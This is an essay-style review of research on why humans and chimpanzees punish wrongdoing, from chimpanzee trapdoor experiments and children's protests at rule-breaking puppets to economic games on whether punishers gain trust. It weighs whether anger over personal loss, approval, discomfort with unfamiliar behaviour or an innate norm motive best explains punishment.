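National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they've been personally wronged* describes an experiment in which thirteen chimpanzees took turns as victim, thief and actor, in cages around a central space where they could all see one another. The victim moved five sliders to work food down through a transparent puzzle box. Just as the food came within reach, the thief got access to a rope that could drag the food away. The actor could then pull another rope to open a trapdoor in front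 of the thief's cage, dropping the stolen food out of reach. The actor could never get the food, so all it could gain by opening the trapdoor was the thief's loss.

Chimpanzees rarely opened the trapdoor after a theft from another chimpanzee, and did so no more often than when an experimenter had removed the food. Neither dominant chimpanzees nor the victim's relatives punished on the victim's behalf. Riedl and colleagues had thought they might, since dominant chimpanzees sometimes break up fights and relatives might stand up for each other. Only dominant chimpanzees whose own food had gone to a subordinate punished consistently, which Riedl calls punishment of the "might makes right" variety.

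The result for relatives counts against sympathy as the first motive, at least in this species. A subordinate who loses food presumably minds as much as a dominant does but is afraid to retaliate. This adds to Byrnes's story, because where only dominants can safely show anger, onlookers will mostly learn what dominants dislike.

In experiments with chimpanzees and people, being worse off mattered less as a motive to punish than having had something taken. Jensen, Call and Tomasello report in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* that chimpanzees retaliated against those who had stolen food from them, but didn't knock food away from others just because they themselves were worse off. Pedersen and colleagues found something similar in people. Witnesses with $5 envied an unfair dictator who had $9, and 45 others who had started with $9 themselves envied him less. Neither group punished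 significantly.

In Byrnes's example of envy, a child with no juice comes to see Sally, who is drinking juice, as an enemy. This example therefore looks less typical than a theft would. Beth's case falls between the two, because she hasn't taken anything from Alice but is actively working against her.

Some evidence even suggests that chimpanzees want to see an enemy suffer. According to *Human and nonhuman norms*, captive chimpanzees will go to some trouble to watch the punishment of a human who has behaved antisocially towards them. Watching doesn't deter anyone, so this is closer to Schadenfreude Reward than any behavior in the games with money.

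The primatologist Frans de Waal told National Geographic that the trapdoor experiment may have little to do with chimpanzee life, where an animal can seldom remove another's food without getting it. He added that early experiments had wrongly suggested that chimpanzees don't imitate or spontaneously help each other. His caution about negative results is reasonable, but dominant chimpanzees did use the trapdoor when the stolen food was theirs, so the strangeness of the apparatus can't be the whole explanation.

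Some chimpanzees do intervene in conflicts that don't involve them. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* (2012) describes a group whose two top-ranking males broke up conflicts. In three other groups, high-ranking animals of both sexes did so rarely, though more often when the group was unstable. The study suggests they may have acted out of concern for the community. They could also have been asserting their dominance or making allies. Keith Jensen, who worked on the trapdoor experiment, offers a simpler explanation, that "fighting is annoying". If he is right, these chimpanzees are behaving like Alice, turning on whoever is making the noise because it bothers them.

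Chimpanzees seem to have the first step without the second, perhaps because they don't care what others think of them. *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations* reports an experiment in which 14 chimpanzees could deprive a low-ranking female of food or help her get some. In one condition a high-ranking male watched, chosen because a partnership with a dominant animal is valuable. Unlike the children in the study, the chimpanzees did not try to manage their reputations. Subordinate chimpanzees do consider what a dominant can see when choosing which food to go for, so they are probably aware of an observer but not anxious to impress him.

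This explanation fits the two-step account, because a species without Approval Reward should stop at the first step. But it is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's claim that one circuit produces both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Chimpanzees help one another, and if they do so out of sympathy, they should also want others to think well of them. Byrnes could reply that their helpfulness has some simpler cause, as he allows for rats, or that another's gaze affects them less than it affects people, but both replies are guesses.

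Chimpanzees may also lack the understanding that Carol relies on. A young chimpanzee can learn not to touch an angry male's food without forming any idea of what he values. Carol has the much harder task of predicting what Doris will conclude about her from the way she treats Ella.

Alternatively, a chimpanzee bystander may gain little or no approval by punishing a thief. If only the owner minds the theft, the punishment will please the owner at most. In the trapdoor experiment, it might not have pleased even the owner, because dropping the food didn't return it.

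Riedl and colleagues suggest that third-party punishment may have arisen after the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees. If so, anger over personal losses can exist for millions of years without leading to punishment on others' behalf. That fits the order of Byrnes's two steps, but it doesn't show that approval made the difference, since humans also have language and larger groups.

### Whether experiments could settle the matter

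The reader of *Social drives 1* who complained of added mechanisms had asked about cases such as envy of a friend and compassion for an enemy. Each of Byrnes's answers made sense on its own, but the reader couldn't tell whether they all came from a single consistent model. Byrnes's reply to ScienceBall is open to the same complaint, because it answers an objection by adding a step.

ScienceBall's complaint is only partly fair here, because Byrnes had already described the friend-or-enemy setting and the pleasure of seeing enemies suffer. He later added that anger comes before approval, and that even a conflict over dinner can make someone an enemy.

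Byrnes doubts that psychology experiments could decide such questions, and stage fright illustrates why. If nervous speakers look at the audience's eyes more than calm speakers do, he can say that eye contact causes stage fright, but if they look less, he can say that they are avoiding something they find unbearable. Experimenters also can't be sure what participants are thinking about, since a cue on a screen might remind someone of an embarrassing moment at school.

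His other reason is that an experiment is informative only when it can favour one plausible hypothesis over another. He rarely has two, because he finds it hard to come up with even one that fits what we know about neuroscience, evolution and everyday life.

That may be true of the circuit as a whole, but the first punishment has at least three rival explanations: approval, sympathy and anger over a personal loss. They lead to different predictions about how an unobserved witness will behave. If Pedersen and colleagues had found that witnesses punished as often as victims and were just as angry, Byrnes's first step would have looked unnecessary. He could no doubt have explained the result, but sympathy would have explained it more simply.

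The reader also proposed an experiment that comes close to testing the first step directly. Participants would miss out on something they wanted because of another person's choice, because of bad luck, or because there wasn't enough for anyone. The reader expected frustration in every case, but a surge of hostility only when another person was responsible. The pizza example suggests the same result, but in the juice example the thirsty child begins to see Sally as an enemy even though she has deprived nobody of juice. As long as Byrnes accepts both examples, he can explain hostility after bad luck as easily as its absence. The experiment would be a real test if he first specified, as ScienceBall asked, what changes the friend-or-enemy setting.

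## Why people punish harmless violations

ScienceBall's comment also points out that people sometimes punish violations that hurt nobody, which ScienceBall calls "fashion crimes". This is harder to explain than punishing theft or lying, because sympathy can't be the motive. ScienceBall suggests that either people learn to punish harmful violations and then mistakenly extend the habit to harmless ones, or they have some third motive.

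Anger over a personal loss doesn't easily explain why people punish harmless violations either. In Byrnes's dinner example, Beth's lobbying could give Alice a worse evening, but a stranger in skinny jeans isn't asking anyone else to wear them. A man who mocks him may find the jeans ugly, or worry that his own baggy ones will soon look dated. These losses are small, and if every annoyance counts as a loss, any punishment could be explained as anger.

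Approval explains the mockery more easily, provided onlookers already know that people punish what they dislike. Carol can please Doris by getting angry at a liar or at a man in the wrong trousers, depending only on what Doris likes.

Some violations look harmless only to outsiders. Among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, only men who have proved themselves by hunting big game may eat certain cuts of meat. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* (Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2022) reports that a Hadza hunter may believe that breaking this rule causes serious illness or death. When he scolds a friend for eating the meat, he could be trying to save the friend's life. The clearest tests of why people punish harmless violations are therefore norms that nobody thinks it harmful to break, such as fashions and the rules of invented games.

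### Children who object when a puppet plays wrongly

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught arbitrary games to four groups of 24 German-speaking two- and three-year-olds and watched how they reacted when a puppet played a game wrong.

In the first study, an experimenter showed each child that a building block could be moved into a gutter at the end of a board either by pushing it with a bat or by tilting the board. In some tasks she called the pushing "daxing" and treated the tilting as an accidental mistake. In others she presented both methods as equally good. After the child had a turn, a puppet called Max arrived. He announced that he was going to dax in the first kind of task, and that he was going to show the child something in the second. In both, he then tilted the board.

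The researchers distinguished protests that appealed to how the game should go ("It does not go like this!") from simple commands ("Take the stick!"). Three-year-olds appealed to the rules more often when tilting was a mistake than when it wasn't. Two-year-olds showed no reliable difference on this measure. When the researchers counted commands as well, the children as a whole protested more when Max was making a mistake.

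The second study made the comparison stricter. Another group of three-year-olds first played with building blocks in the ordinary way. They then learned a game in which a half-red, half-blue block served as a die, and a player could put a block through a hole in a wall only when blue came up. Max then arrived and built something. If he had said he wanted to dax too, building was a mistake, but if he had said he would rather build, it wasn't. The children protested much more in the first case. Setting aside differences between individual children, Max's announcement accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in protest. Two-year-olds showed the same pattern in a simpler game, though they hardly ever appealed to the rules.

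The children can't just have disliked building, because they rarely objected to it when Max wasn't playing the game. Rakoczy (2008), in *Taking Fiction Seriously*, used a similar method with pretend play, where the players make up the rules as they go along. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) conclude from this line of research that children as young as two or three understand the rules of both kinds of game. Children also don't seem to need to be told that a rule exists. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, adults demonstrated new actions without using any phrase such as "this is the way it goes".

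*Young children's creation and transmission of social norms* interprets the protests at Max as evidence that children apply conventional norms even when a breach doesn't affect them. That may go too far, because the child had just been playing the game and Max had asked to join in. Someone who joins a game and ignores its rules can spoil it for the other players, so the child may have been annoyed that Max was spoiling hers. An experiment could make this explanation less likely by having her watch Max play alone after she had finished.

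### Whether a protest is a punishment

These protests count as norm enforcement, but the researchers never tested whether the children wanted Max to suffer. "Take the stick!" is also useful advice when Max has said he wants to dax, because he is failing. When he says he would rather build, he succeeds. A child who only wanted to help Max do what he was trying to do would therefore speak up only in the first case. So sympathy can explain why people correct harmless mistakes, but not why they punish them.

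The experiment's warm-up gives this reading some support. Max made practical mistakes, such as forgetting an object he needed, and the children could tell him what was missing or hand it to him. Children who stepped in more often during the warm-up also protested more later (r = 0.46, or 0.32 after controlling for age). Rakoczy and colleagues attribute this correlation to differences in children's general willingness to intervene, since a shy child may notice a mistake and say nothing. But we would also expect it if the protests were partly attempts to help.

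Gonzalez-Cabrera groups correction and punishment as "corrective attitudes", which range from teaching someone the right way to do something to scorn and costly sanctions. This grouping is reasonable for describing what norms are like, but it hides a difference in motive. A person can tell Max to take the stick without any hostility, while mocking a stranger's jeans does nothing to help the stranger.

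Games may also be a poor model for other norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so studying them reveals little about how children come to understand norms. Someone who ignores the rules of daxing isn't daxing, but a man can break a fashion norm by wearing unfashionable jeans and still be dressed.

Research on musical taste comes closer to fashion. Heyes cites a study in which researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that listening to a certain kind of music was common in a group. The children then disapproved of a group member who listened to something else, giving reasons such as "that's not allowed", even though nobody had been hurt or had asked for help choosing music.

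The study measured only disapproval. Six-year-olds will make a sacrifice to punish someone who divides things unequally between others, but an unequal division leaves someone worse off. None of these experiments shows young children doing the same when a violation harms no one.

### Habits that spread from harmful violations

ScienceBall first suggested misgeneralisation, in which someone learns a response in one situation and wrongly applies it in another. Suppose a girl finds that scolding boys who hit people makes them stop, which relieves her distress. Hitting is against the rules, so she may come to react to rule-breaking in general and scold a boy for wearing odd socks. Heyes mentions a related possibility, that people punish on others' behalf because punishing for selfish reasons has been rewarding in the past.

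If so, people should punish harmful violations first and then harmless ones that resemble them. The habit of punishing harmless ones should also fade, because scolding the boy about his socks relieves nobody's distress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping a hit brings the girl relief worth 4 and that the effort of scolding subtracts 1. She then expects to gain 3 by scolding the boy in odd socks, but loses 1. If each disappointment moves her expectation a fifth of the way towards the true result, it falls from 3 to 2.2, then to 1.56, and she should stop after the seventh scolding, when it becomes negative.

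Misgeneralisation could therefore start the punishment of harmless violations, but it doesn't explain why adults go on caring about one another's clothes for decades, so something else has to reward them for it. If the girl's friends laughed at the socks with her, their approval could keep her doing it long after she had learned that odd socks do no harm.

However, she may not need to make a mistake. By ScienceBall's own argument, approval can motivate punishment as soon as people know that others punish what they dislike. They could learn this entirely from the punishment of thieves and bullies. Someone who wanted to show a taste for baggy jeans could then mock skinny ones, and onlookers would correctly generalise from the earlier cases to infer that the mocker dislikes skinny jeans. On this view, the punishment of harmless violations needs no separate cause to get started.

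How people interpret the mockery of a stranger's jeans depends on what earlier punishment taught them. If they had only seen punishers protect victims, they might conclude that people punish those who hurt others, and could then take the mockery for plain aggression. Family quarrels over pizza and sushi would teach them that people also punish harmless preferences, because nobody thinks that wanting sushi hurts anyone. Early anger over conflicting preferences would therefore have been better preparation for enforcing fashions than early sympathy, even if nobody was ever angry about jeans.

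### A motive to punish rule-breaking itself

ScienceBall also suggested a third motive, and some philosophers had already proposed one. In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, a chapter first published in 2006, Sripada and Stich (2012) argue that people have innate mental mechanisms for norms. One mechanism detects signs that a norm exists, identifies what it requires and stores it in a "norm database". A second makes the person want to follow the stored rules and punish anyone who breaks them. Both motives are intrinsic, meaning that the person wants to follow the rules and punish violators for its own sake.

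The database can hold a rule about killing or a rule about hats, so harmless violations pose no special difficulty for this theory. It predicts that a person who has absorbed a dress code will want to punish people who break it, even if she is alone, has lost nothing and expects no praise. Sripada and Stich claim this only for breaches that are noticeable and serious enough, and they add that other motives can hold the punisher back.

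Some researchers consider experimental games the best evidence for an intrinsic motive to punish. In Fehr and Gaechter's experiment, 240 people played in groups of four whose membership changed after every round, so a punisher could not expect better treatment later from the person she punished. Even so, 84.3 per cent of the players punished at least once in six rounds, and 34.3 per cent did so five times or more. But the violations they punished weren't harmless, because a player who invested nothing while the others invested everything left each of them 8 units poorer than if he had invested everything too.

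Sripada and Stich also describe a study by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues in which people watched films of a transgression and chose between endings. Viewers preferred endings in which the wrongdoer suffered, knew why and was publicly humiliated. They rejected an ending in which he felt real remorse and became a better person. This suggests that people want wrongdoers to suffer as well as to stop. But Byrnes's Schadenfreude Reward would produce the same preference once viewers saw the wrongdoer as an enemy, so the study doesn't show that they want him to suffer because he broke a rule.

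Evidence from outside the laboratory is less favourable. Heyes reports that people in small-scale societies rarely make sacrifices to punish others unless they or their relatives have suffered serious harm. If rule-breaking alone provoked a strong wish to punish, punishment should depend less on harm. A weak wish could still explain ridicule, which requires little sacrifice.

### Whether the motive is made of something simpler

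A motive to punish rule-breaking could be a basic part of the mind or a combination of more familiar motives. The philosopher Daniel Kelly compares these possibilities in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*. He thinks nobody has ruled out a basic motive, but he doesn't claim that one exists.

Kelly starts by distinguishing rules that people follow for some external reason from rules that they have internalised. A driver who keeps to 55 miles per hour only to avoid a ticket will speed up where there are no police. If she had internalised the limit, she would feel some pull to obey it there too.

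Kelly describes one view on which the mind attaches each internalised rule to an existing emotion, such as anger, so that a violation triggers that emotion. The man who mocks skinny jeans would then be angry because someone had broken a rule, even if he had lost nothing. A second view adds other sources of motivation, such as desires and the tendency to imitate. Kelly remarks that imitation more easily explains why people follow norms than why they enforce them, so following and enforcing may have different sources. Approval could be one source of enforcement.

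On a third view, the emotions are made up of simpler pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Only the fourth view treats the wish to uphold norms as basic. Kelly suggests that its supporters could look for signs of this motive in other animals, as the philosopher Peter Carruthers did for curiosity, or rule out every other explanation. Ruling out the others will be difficult while approval and anger remain plausible explanations.

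Byrnes's model gives another reason for doubt, since its innate circuits have no signal for a broken rule. Sripada and Stich could reply that genes build the database and experience fills it. But then the brain would need some way to tell which of its thoughts are rules to enforce. It would have to separate them from rules it merely knows about, as in Kelly's example of a scholar who knows the norms of ancient Sparta in detail but doesn't want to enforce any of them.

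### Why an innate motive doesn't remove the starting problem

Someone with an innate wish to punish rule-breakers would punish them whether or not she expected anyone to approve. This solves the starting problem for an individual alive today, but leaves open how the wish evolved. As Heyes explains, supporters of an innate norm psychology generally hold that culturally transmitted norms affected who survived and reproduced, and so favoured minds specialised for handling norms. On that account, norms existed before the innate wish to punish. If those early norms needed enforcement, the people who enforced them must have had other reasons.

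The database raises a similar difficulty. If people recognised norms by seeing others punish violators, a group in which nobody had yet punished anyone would have no rules to enforce, however eager its members were to punish rule-breakers. The difficulty disappears if people treated any common behaviour as a rule, and there is good evidence that they tend to do this. The children in the music study did, and in a survey of 30 European countries, adults who thought a questionable act was common also tended to find it easier to justify.

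It is still unclear why natural selection would favour people who quarrelled over harmless differences. Once punishment is widespread, it may be able to stabilise almost any behaviour, but the first people to punish someone for wearing an odd hat would have risked a fight for no obvious gain. An innate motive might therefore explain why enforcement is so common and persistent now, while anger, sympathy or something simpler might explain how it began.

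### Discomfort with unfamiliar behaviour

Heyes offers a simpler account of how this punishment begins. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar, and unexpected events usually cause an unpleasant jolt. Someone who sees an unusual act therefore feels slightly worse and becomes less friendly towards the person doing it. She gives that person a cold look even if she doesn't think the act is wrong or intend to change it. Many animals, from hamsters to turtles, also turn aggressive when they are in pain or stressed, so it is plausible that people direct vague discomfort at whoever is nearby.

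Enforcement of this kind doesn't require earlier enforcers to learn from. It needs only regular behaviour, such as a group in which nearly everyone wears baggy jeans. It also gives the punisher something to lose, as Byrnes's account of anger requires, because a stranger in skinny jeans slightly disturbs his comfort and may start to look like an enemy. The punisher doesn't have to recognise a rule, since any brain that learns from failed predictions already has a signal for the unexpected. Heyes cites a finding that fits this idea especially well. Children and adults disapprove even of animals that behave unusually for their species, although those animals can hardly have broken a social norm.

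In Heyes's account, mature enforcement develops later. As children come to understand what other people expect, conversation teaches them to think in terms of what is required or forbidden. They also learn to interpret their discomfort as righteous indignation. Only this stage of learned enforcement depends on people who already enforce norms and talk about them. Even then, she argues, a child with no earlier habit of following and enforcing norms would struggle to understand what those people were talking about.

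However, familiarity alone does not explain fashion well. Thirteen-year-olds see 40-year-olds at home and at school every day, yet many would rather dress like 17-year-olds. A man whose friends wear baggy jeans might ridicule skinny ones even if they were the most common trousers in town. In both cases, people seem to uphold the tastes of those they admire, even when other tastes are more familiar.

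The second study with Max is also hard to square with the simplest version of the idea. Heyes suggests that children protest in such experiments because the puppet's action is unfamiliar and they expect to miss out on a reward. She thinks that some have learned by the age of three that words like "No!" and "must" are good at changing what others do. She predicts that protests will decline as the puppet's action becomes more familiar. But in the second study, Max's mistake was to build with blocks, which the children had done themselves before the game started, and they still protested when he had said he was going to dax.

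Heyes can reply that building is unfamiliar when it follows an announcement about daxing, because the processes she describes track what people do in similar circumstances. That is fair, but a child who tracks what people do after announcing a game has already learned something close to its rules. A better test would be another of her proposals, in which experimenters first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does and then let them watch the puppet. If the children learned only from rewards, they should protest when the puppet copies the adult.

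### Shared plans, respect and inherited learning

Gonzalez-Cabrera proposes a longer sequence of steps. Many mammals can plan, as when a rat uses a mental map of a maze to choose a route to food. Great apes can also track other individuals' goals, including the demands of a dominant animal. Humans then evolved a motivation to share goals and plans, which allowed them to move from thinking about "what I should do" to thinking about "what we should do". He thinks that apes' plans are too self-centred to make them correct others when doing so would harm their own interests. Female chimpanzees who join a new group adopt its way of cracking nuts, but they may simply be copying influential animals.

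Gonzalez-Cabrera's account is useful because it addresses why people want others to hold the same norms. A hunter who leaves his position can ruin the hunt for everyone, so his companions have good reason to correct him, but their anger would again be over a personal loss. People would feel the same way about clothing only after they had begun to treat arbitrary customs as shared plans too. Gonzalez-Cabrera traces the human ability to share plans to biological evolution, whereas Heyes thinks children learn from other people how to think about norms.

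Respect may be another general motive behind enforcement. Gervais, in *Sentiments, Respect, and the Evolution of Norm Psychology*, argues that people judge others on how capable they are and how much they consider other people's wishes. People feel contempt for those who do badly on either count, and this leads to intolerance and exclusion. Unfamiliar customs can provoke contempt because they suggest that a person has different standards and may not be trustworthy. A stranger in the wrong jeans would then start closer to "enemy" in Byrnes's terms. If this is right, the man's mockery should soften when he learns something impressive about the stranger, even if his friends still hate the jeans.

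Critics of Heyes object that if the ability to think about norms was so useful, genes that made it easier to acquire should have spread until it became innate. Heyes replies by citing research on fear, which suggests that people notice snakes more readily than flowers, apparently for genetic reasons, but learn about both in the same way. Genes could similarly have made people more attentive to faces and more sensitive to social rewards without creating a special motive to enforce norms. Approval Reward fits this account fairly well, since it is an innate social reward that isn't specific to norms.

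Responding to Heyes, Kish Bar-On and Lamm (2023) extend the case against innateness from norms to the human tendency to form groups in *Neither Human Normativity nor Human Groupness Are in Humanity's Genes*. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* treats failed predictions, learning from reward, shared intentions and specialised adaptations as rival proposals, and recommends a pluralist approach. That seems sensible for harmless violations, since discomfort could make someone frown at an odd hat and approval could turn the frown into open mockery.

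### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose that a woman regularly mocks people for wearing skinny jeans.

| Why she mocks them | If nobody is watching | If skinny jeans become common | If people she admires start wearing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misgeneralisation** | She continues until she learns that it achieves nothing | She has more chances to learn this | Little change |
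| **A separate motive** | She continues | She continues while she still holds the rule | She continues while she still holds the rule |
| **Unfamiliarity** | She continues | She stops | She stops only as she gets used to them |
| **Approval** | She does it less, with only imagined approval to reward her | She continues if those she admires still dislike them | She stops |

The last column would be the most informative, because admired people can change their tastes well before a style becomes common. Researchers could tell participants that an admired group had just adopted a harmless but still rare habit, then let the participants criticise a stranger for it in private. Approval would be the better explanation if participants immediately stopped criticising the habit, and unfamiliarity would be the better one if they stopped only after seeing it many times.

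Existing experiments come closest to testing the first column, though they mostly concern unfair divisions of money. Heyes cites studies in everyday settings in which Western adults seldom punished on someone else's behalf, at their own expense, when nobody was watching. In the laboratory, however, adults have paid to punish offenders who would never find out they had been punished. The experimenter could still see what the adults did, so this doesn't establish that their motive needs no audience.

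## Whether punishing others earns approval

Byrnes and ScienceBall disagree about how punishment starts, but both think approval can keep it going once people know what punishment means. They could be wrong, because onlookers who hear a woman scold a queue-jumper might decide only that she is bad-tempered. If that reaction is common, people who punish to win approval would usually be disappointed and would eventually stop.

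### Trusted but not liked

In *Reputational benefits for altruistic punishment*, Barclay (2006) ran four studies with McMaster University students to test what people think of punishers. The students played a version of Fehr and Gaechter's game in groups of four. In each round, each player had 10 "lab dollars" to keep or put into the common fund, and could pay $1 to remove $3 from another player.

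In the first study, 52 students played five rounds with computer players, one of them selfish. They then rated hypothetical people who did or didn't punish non-contributors. The students considered punishers more trustworthy, more concerned with the group and more worthy of respect, but no nicer. However, students who had spent more on punishment themselves tended to think punishers were nicer than non-punishers (r = 0.36).

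Carol wants to impress Doris, so being respected without being liked is probably enough for her. It may be less rewarding for someone who wants her friends to be glad to see her.

Ratings are free, so Barclay next tested whether students would risk money on a punisher. After the group game, each student had $10 and could send any part of it to another player. The experimenter would triple the amount, and the recipient would choose how much to return. In the second study, 22 students played one round of the group game with three computer players. One computer player contributed $1 and the other two contributed $7 each, but only one of those two paid to punish the low contributor. The students sent less to the low contributor than to the other two. Fifteen students sent the same amount to the punisher and the non-punisher, four sent more to the punisher, and three sent more to the non-punisher.

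The third study ran for five rounds and found a different result. Its 27 students watched a low contributor give almost nothing for several rounds and then give more after repeated punishment. Eleven students trusted one of the two generous players more than the other, and nine of those 11 favored the punisher. The average difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). If indifferent observers count as zero, the toy model's payoffs would leave a punisher about 2.4 units better off with four observers from this study and almost exactly even with four from the one-round study.

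Barclay suggests several reasons why the longer game might matter. Repeated low contributions look more deliberate than a single one, which could be a mistake. Students could also see that punishment worked. If they trusted the punisher for that reason, they may have been grateful for a larger fund rather than impressed by what the punishment showed about her values. Every observer in these games was also a victim of the low contributor, so their trust resembles the gratitude people in a queue feel toward someone who sends a queue-jumper to the back.

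The students who trusted the punisher more had mostly punished more than average themselves. Those who had punished less trusted the two generous players equally. This fits Byrnes's emphasis on friends and idols, because a punisher gains most from an audience that already cares about the violation.

The students' approval was also limited. In another task, they decided how much of $24 to return to a supposed partner. They returned an average of $10.30 to the punisher and $12.90 to the non-punisher, a difference that wasn't significant in such a small group. They also hardly ever punished the generous player who had failed to punish, spending an average of $0.30 on this over five rounds, compared with $0.20 on punishing the punisher. A bystander who doesn't punish may therefore miss out on some trust, but she has little reason to fear punishment.

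A 2016 *Nature* study by Jillian Jordan, David Rand and colleagues examined punishment by people whom the selfish act hadn't harmed. According to Medical News Today, the study showed that such punishment signals trustworthiness and that punishers gain more in reputation than they initially lose. Carol's situation is closer to this than to a game in which everyone loses money to the same person.

### When onlookers can compare punishers with helpers

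A person who wants to look trustworthy can also help the victim, and observers seem to prefer that. *Why we don't always punish* reports that 82 per cent of participants preferred third parties who compensated a victim. Participants were more willing to choose a punisher as a trust game partner if he had acted on someone else's behalf than if he had been the victim himself, by almost a full standard deviation (g = 0.98).

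Participants also judged inaction more harshly in third parties than in victims. They favoured people who accepted an unfair offer 73 per cent of the time when those people were the victims, but only 45 per cent when they were third parties accepting on someone else's behalf. This may be because letting the matter drop seems easy-going in a victim but uncaring in a bystander.

These results fit Byrnes's two-step account. Someone like Alice, who lashes out over her own loss, gets little approval for it, so her anger has to be enough to motivate her. People gain approval more readily when they punish on others' behalf, behaviour that anger over personal losses does not explain.

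However, approval should often lead people away from punishment. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* describes a game in which people could spend money on punishing or helping. They spent more on both when another person would see their choice, but the increase was larger for helping. Observers also preferred helpers more strongly than they preferred punishers. The study concludes that punishment can signal cooperative intentions, but more ambiguously than help does.

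The ambiguity may arise partly because people can enjoy punishing. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* contrasts the two groups. Someone who rushes to help without thinking of herself seems devoted to the victim, but someone who rushes to punish in the same way could be devoted to the victim or just have a temper.

The punisher's status may also matter. *Both Loved and Feared* finds that third-party punishers come across as formidable and likeable, a more favorable result than in Barclay's first study. But it adds that perhaps only dominant people can get these benefits. If so, a timid boy who wants his classmates' approval may have little to gain from confronting a bully, even if they all hate bullying.

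Helping should compete least with punishing as a way to earn approval when a violation has no victim. Nobody needs compensation when a stranger wears skinny jeans, so a man can't show his friends what he values by helping. He can still show them by wearing baggy jeans himself, but he probably does that already.

### Punishment of people who did nothing wrong

Barclay's fourth study had no computer players. Sixty students played in 15 groups and punished one another 113 times. Barclay classified a punishment as justified if the punisher had given more than the person she punished, and if it fell on the lowest contributor or on several players from the bottom up. Sixty-four punishments met this standard. Of the other 49, 23 were retaliation for punishment in the previous round, and in another 12 a low contributor punished everyone.

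After allowing for how trusting each group was, Barclay found that observers gave more money in the trust game to players who did more justified punishing (a standardised effect of 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match). They gave less, by almost the same amount, to players who did more unjustified punishing. Justified punishers could not by definition be the lowest contributors, so they might have earned trust by being more generous rather than by punishing. When Barclay left out the lowest contributor in each group, the effect of justified punishment remained positive but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058).

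The result supports the premise that Byrnes and ScienceBall share, because onlookers considered whom a player punished and did not treat all punishment as mere aggression. But more than two fifths of the punishments were of a kind that tended to make others trust the punisher less, and the wish for approval explains those poorly. Retaliation looks more like Alice's anger at Beth, and players kept retaliating in full view of people who thought less of them for it.

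These students seem to have mostly agreed that a player who gave nothing deserved punishment more than one who gave generously. Members of another group might resent a generous player for making them look stingy, so punishing him would please them. Byrnes's theory allows for this, because if approval sustains punishment, it can also sustain the punishment of cooperative people.

The danger is greater when punishers gain no matter whom they punish. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports experiments in which third parties made money by punishing. Cooperation fell, and the only remedy that worked was to let third parties punish only unfair offers. Players who stood to benefit from fair offers still tended to choose games with paid punishers, which reduced their expected earnings by nearly 20 per cent. They apparently assumed that paying punishers would lead to more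 punishment, and that this would make people behave better.

Although approval differs from money, a crowd that applauds every denunciation gives punishers a similar incentive. People who hear only the denunciation can't tell whether it was fair. If they applaud anyway, their approval keeps people punishing others without maintaining the norm.

### With and without an audience

People who punish for approval should do it more when others can see them. Support for this comes from the players who spent more on punishment when observed, though they increased their spending on help by more. *“Watching Eyes” Triggers Third-Party Punishment* also calls it a well-known finding that visibility may affect third parties' willingness to punish. But people sometimes punish in anonymous games, where no one they know will learn what they did.

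In *Signaling when no one is watching*, Jordan and Rand (2020) argue that people learn to act as though their reputation is always at stake, because in ordinary life it usually is. They then apply this rule of thumb in situations where it isn't. In anonymous online experiments with 8,440 participants in total, people reported more outrage at another person's selfishness when they had no chance to share money themselves.

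This pattern makes sense if the participants were unconsciously managing their reputations. Sharing in front of an audience is a direct way to look generous, so people who can share gain less from condemning someone selfish than people who can't. The participants had no audience, but their outrage varied in the way that would have helped their reputations if they'd had one.

Byrnes's explanation, imagined approval, is similar. He thinks that even a secret act resembles earlier occasions when someone was caught or praised, and that this resemblance triggers some reward or displeasure. That could be the mechanism behind Jordan and Rand's rule of thumb. Imagined approval can also explain their main result, because someone who can share can enjoy imagining herself as generous and has less need to imagine herself as indignant.

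An experiment could still separate the two explanations. Before an anonymous game, researchers could ask some participants to think about a close friend who hates moralising, and others about one who admires people who speak out. If participants punish for the imagined approval of particular people, the groups should behave differently straight away. If they follow a general habit of protecting their reputations, the friend's views should matter less.

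Pedersen's solitary witnesses seldom paid to punish, so there is little costly punishment for either explanation to account for. Jordan and Rand's participants could report sincere outrage without spending any money.

### Criticising people one privately agrees with

In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) tested in the laboratory whether people who go along with a group against their own judgement will also criticise someone who doesn't. Their experiment came close to recreating Carol's anger at Ella.

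In the first study, 52 students sat at computers and believed they were tasting wine with five other people, all of whom the computer simulated. They tasted three samples. Wines A and B came from the same bottle, and wine C was the same wine with vinegar in it. Four simulated tasters rated A highly and B even lower than C. The student rated the wines next, and then a fifth simulated taster disagreed with the other four by giving A and B the same mark. A computer crash destroyed one student's data. Of the other 51 students, 27 conformed to the group at least partly, by rating B below A.

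The students then graded one another's skill as tasters. Half believed that everyone would see their grades, and half believed the grades were anonymous. They learned this only after rating the wines, so it can't have affected whether they conformed. Students who had conformed graded the dissenter below the other tasters when they thought the grades were public, but above them when they thought the grades were anonymous. Those who hadn't conformed favoured the dissenter in both cases.

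The second study replaced the wine with a passage that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible, which the experimenters attributed to a Harvard professor. On a scale where an A counts as 4, students who judged the passage in private gave it an average of 1.56, while those who judged it after four simulated readers had praised it gave it 2.73. Students who had praised the passage then graded the other readers. In public they graded its lone critic below the rest, but in private they gave everyone about the same grades.

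Willer and colleagues call this false enforcement. They propose that people who have conformed insincerely worry that others will notice, and so criticise dissenters to look like true believers. The experiments fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one. A student who had publicly called wine B inferior would look foolish if she publicly praised the taster who called it excellent, so she may have wanted only to avoid contradicting herself. In either case, she would be acting out of concern for what others thought, as Byrnes's account requires.

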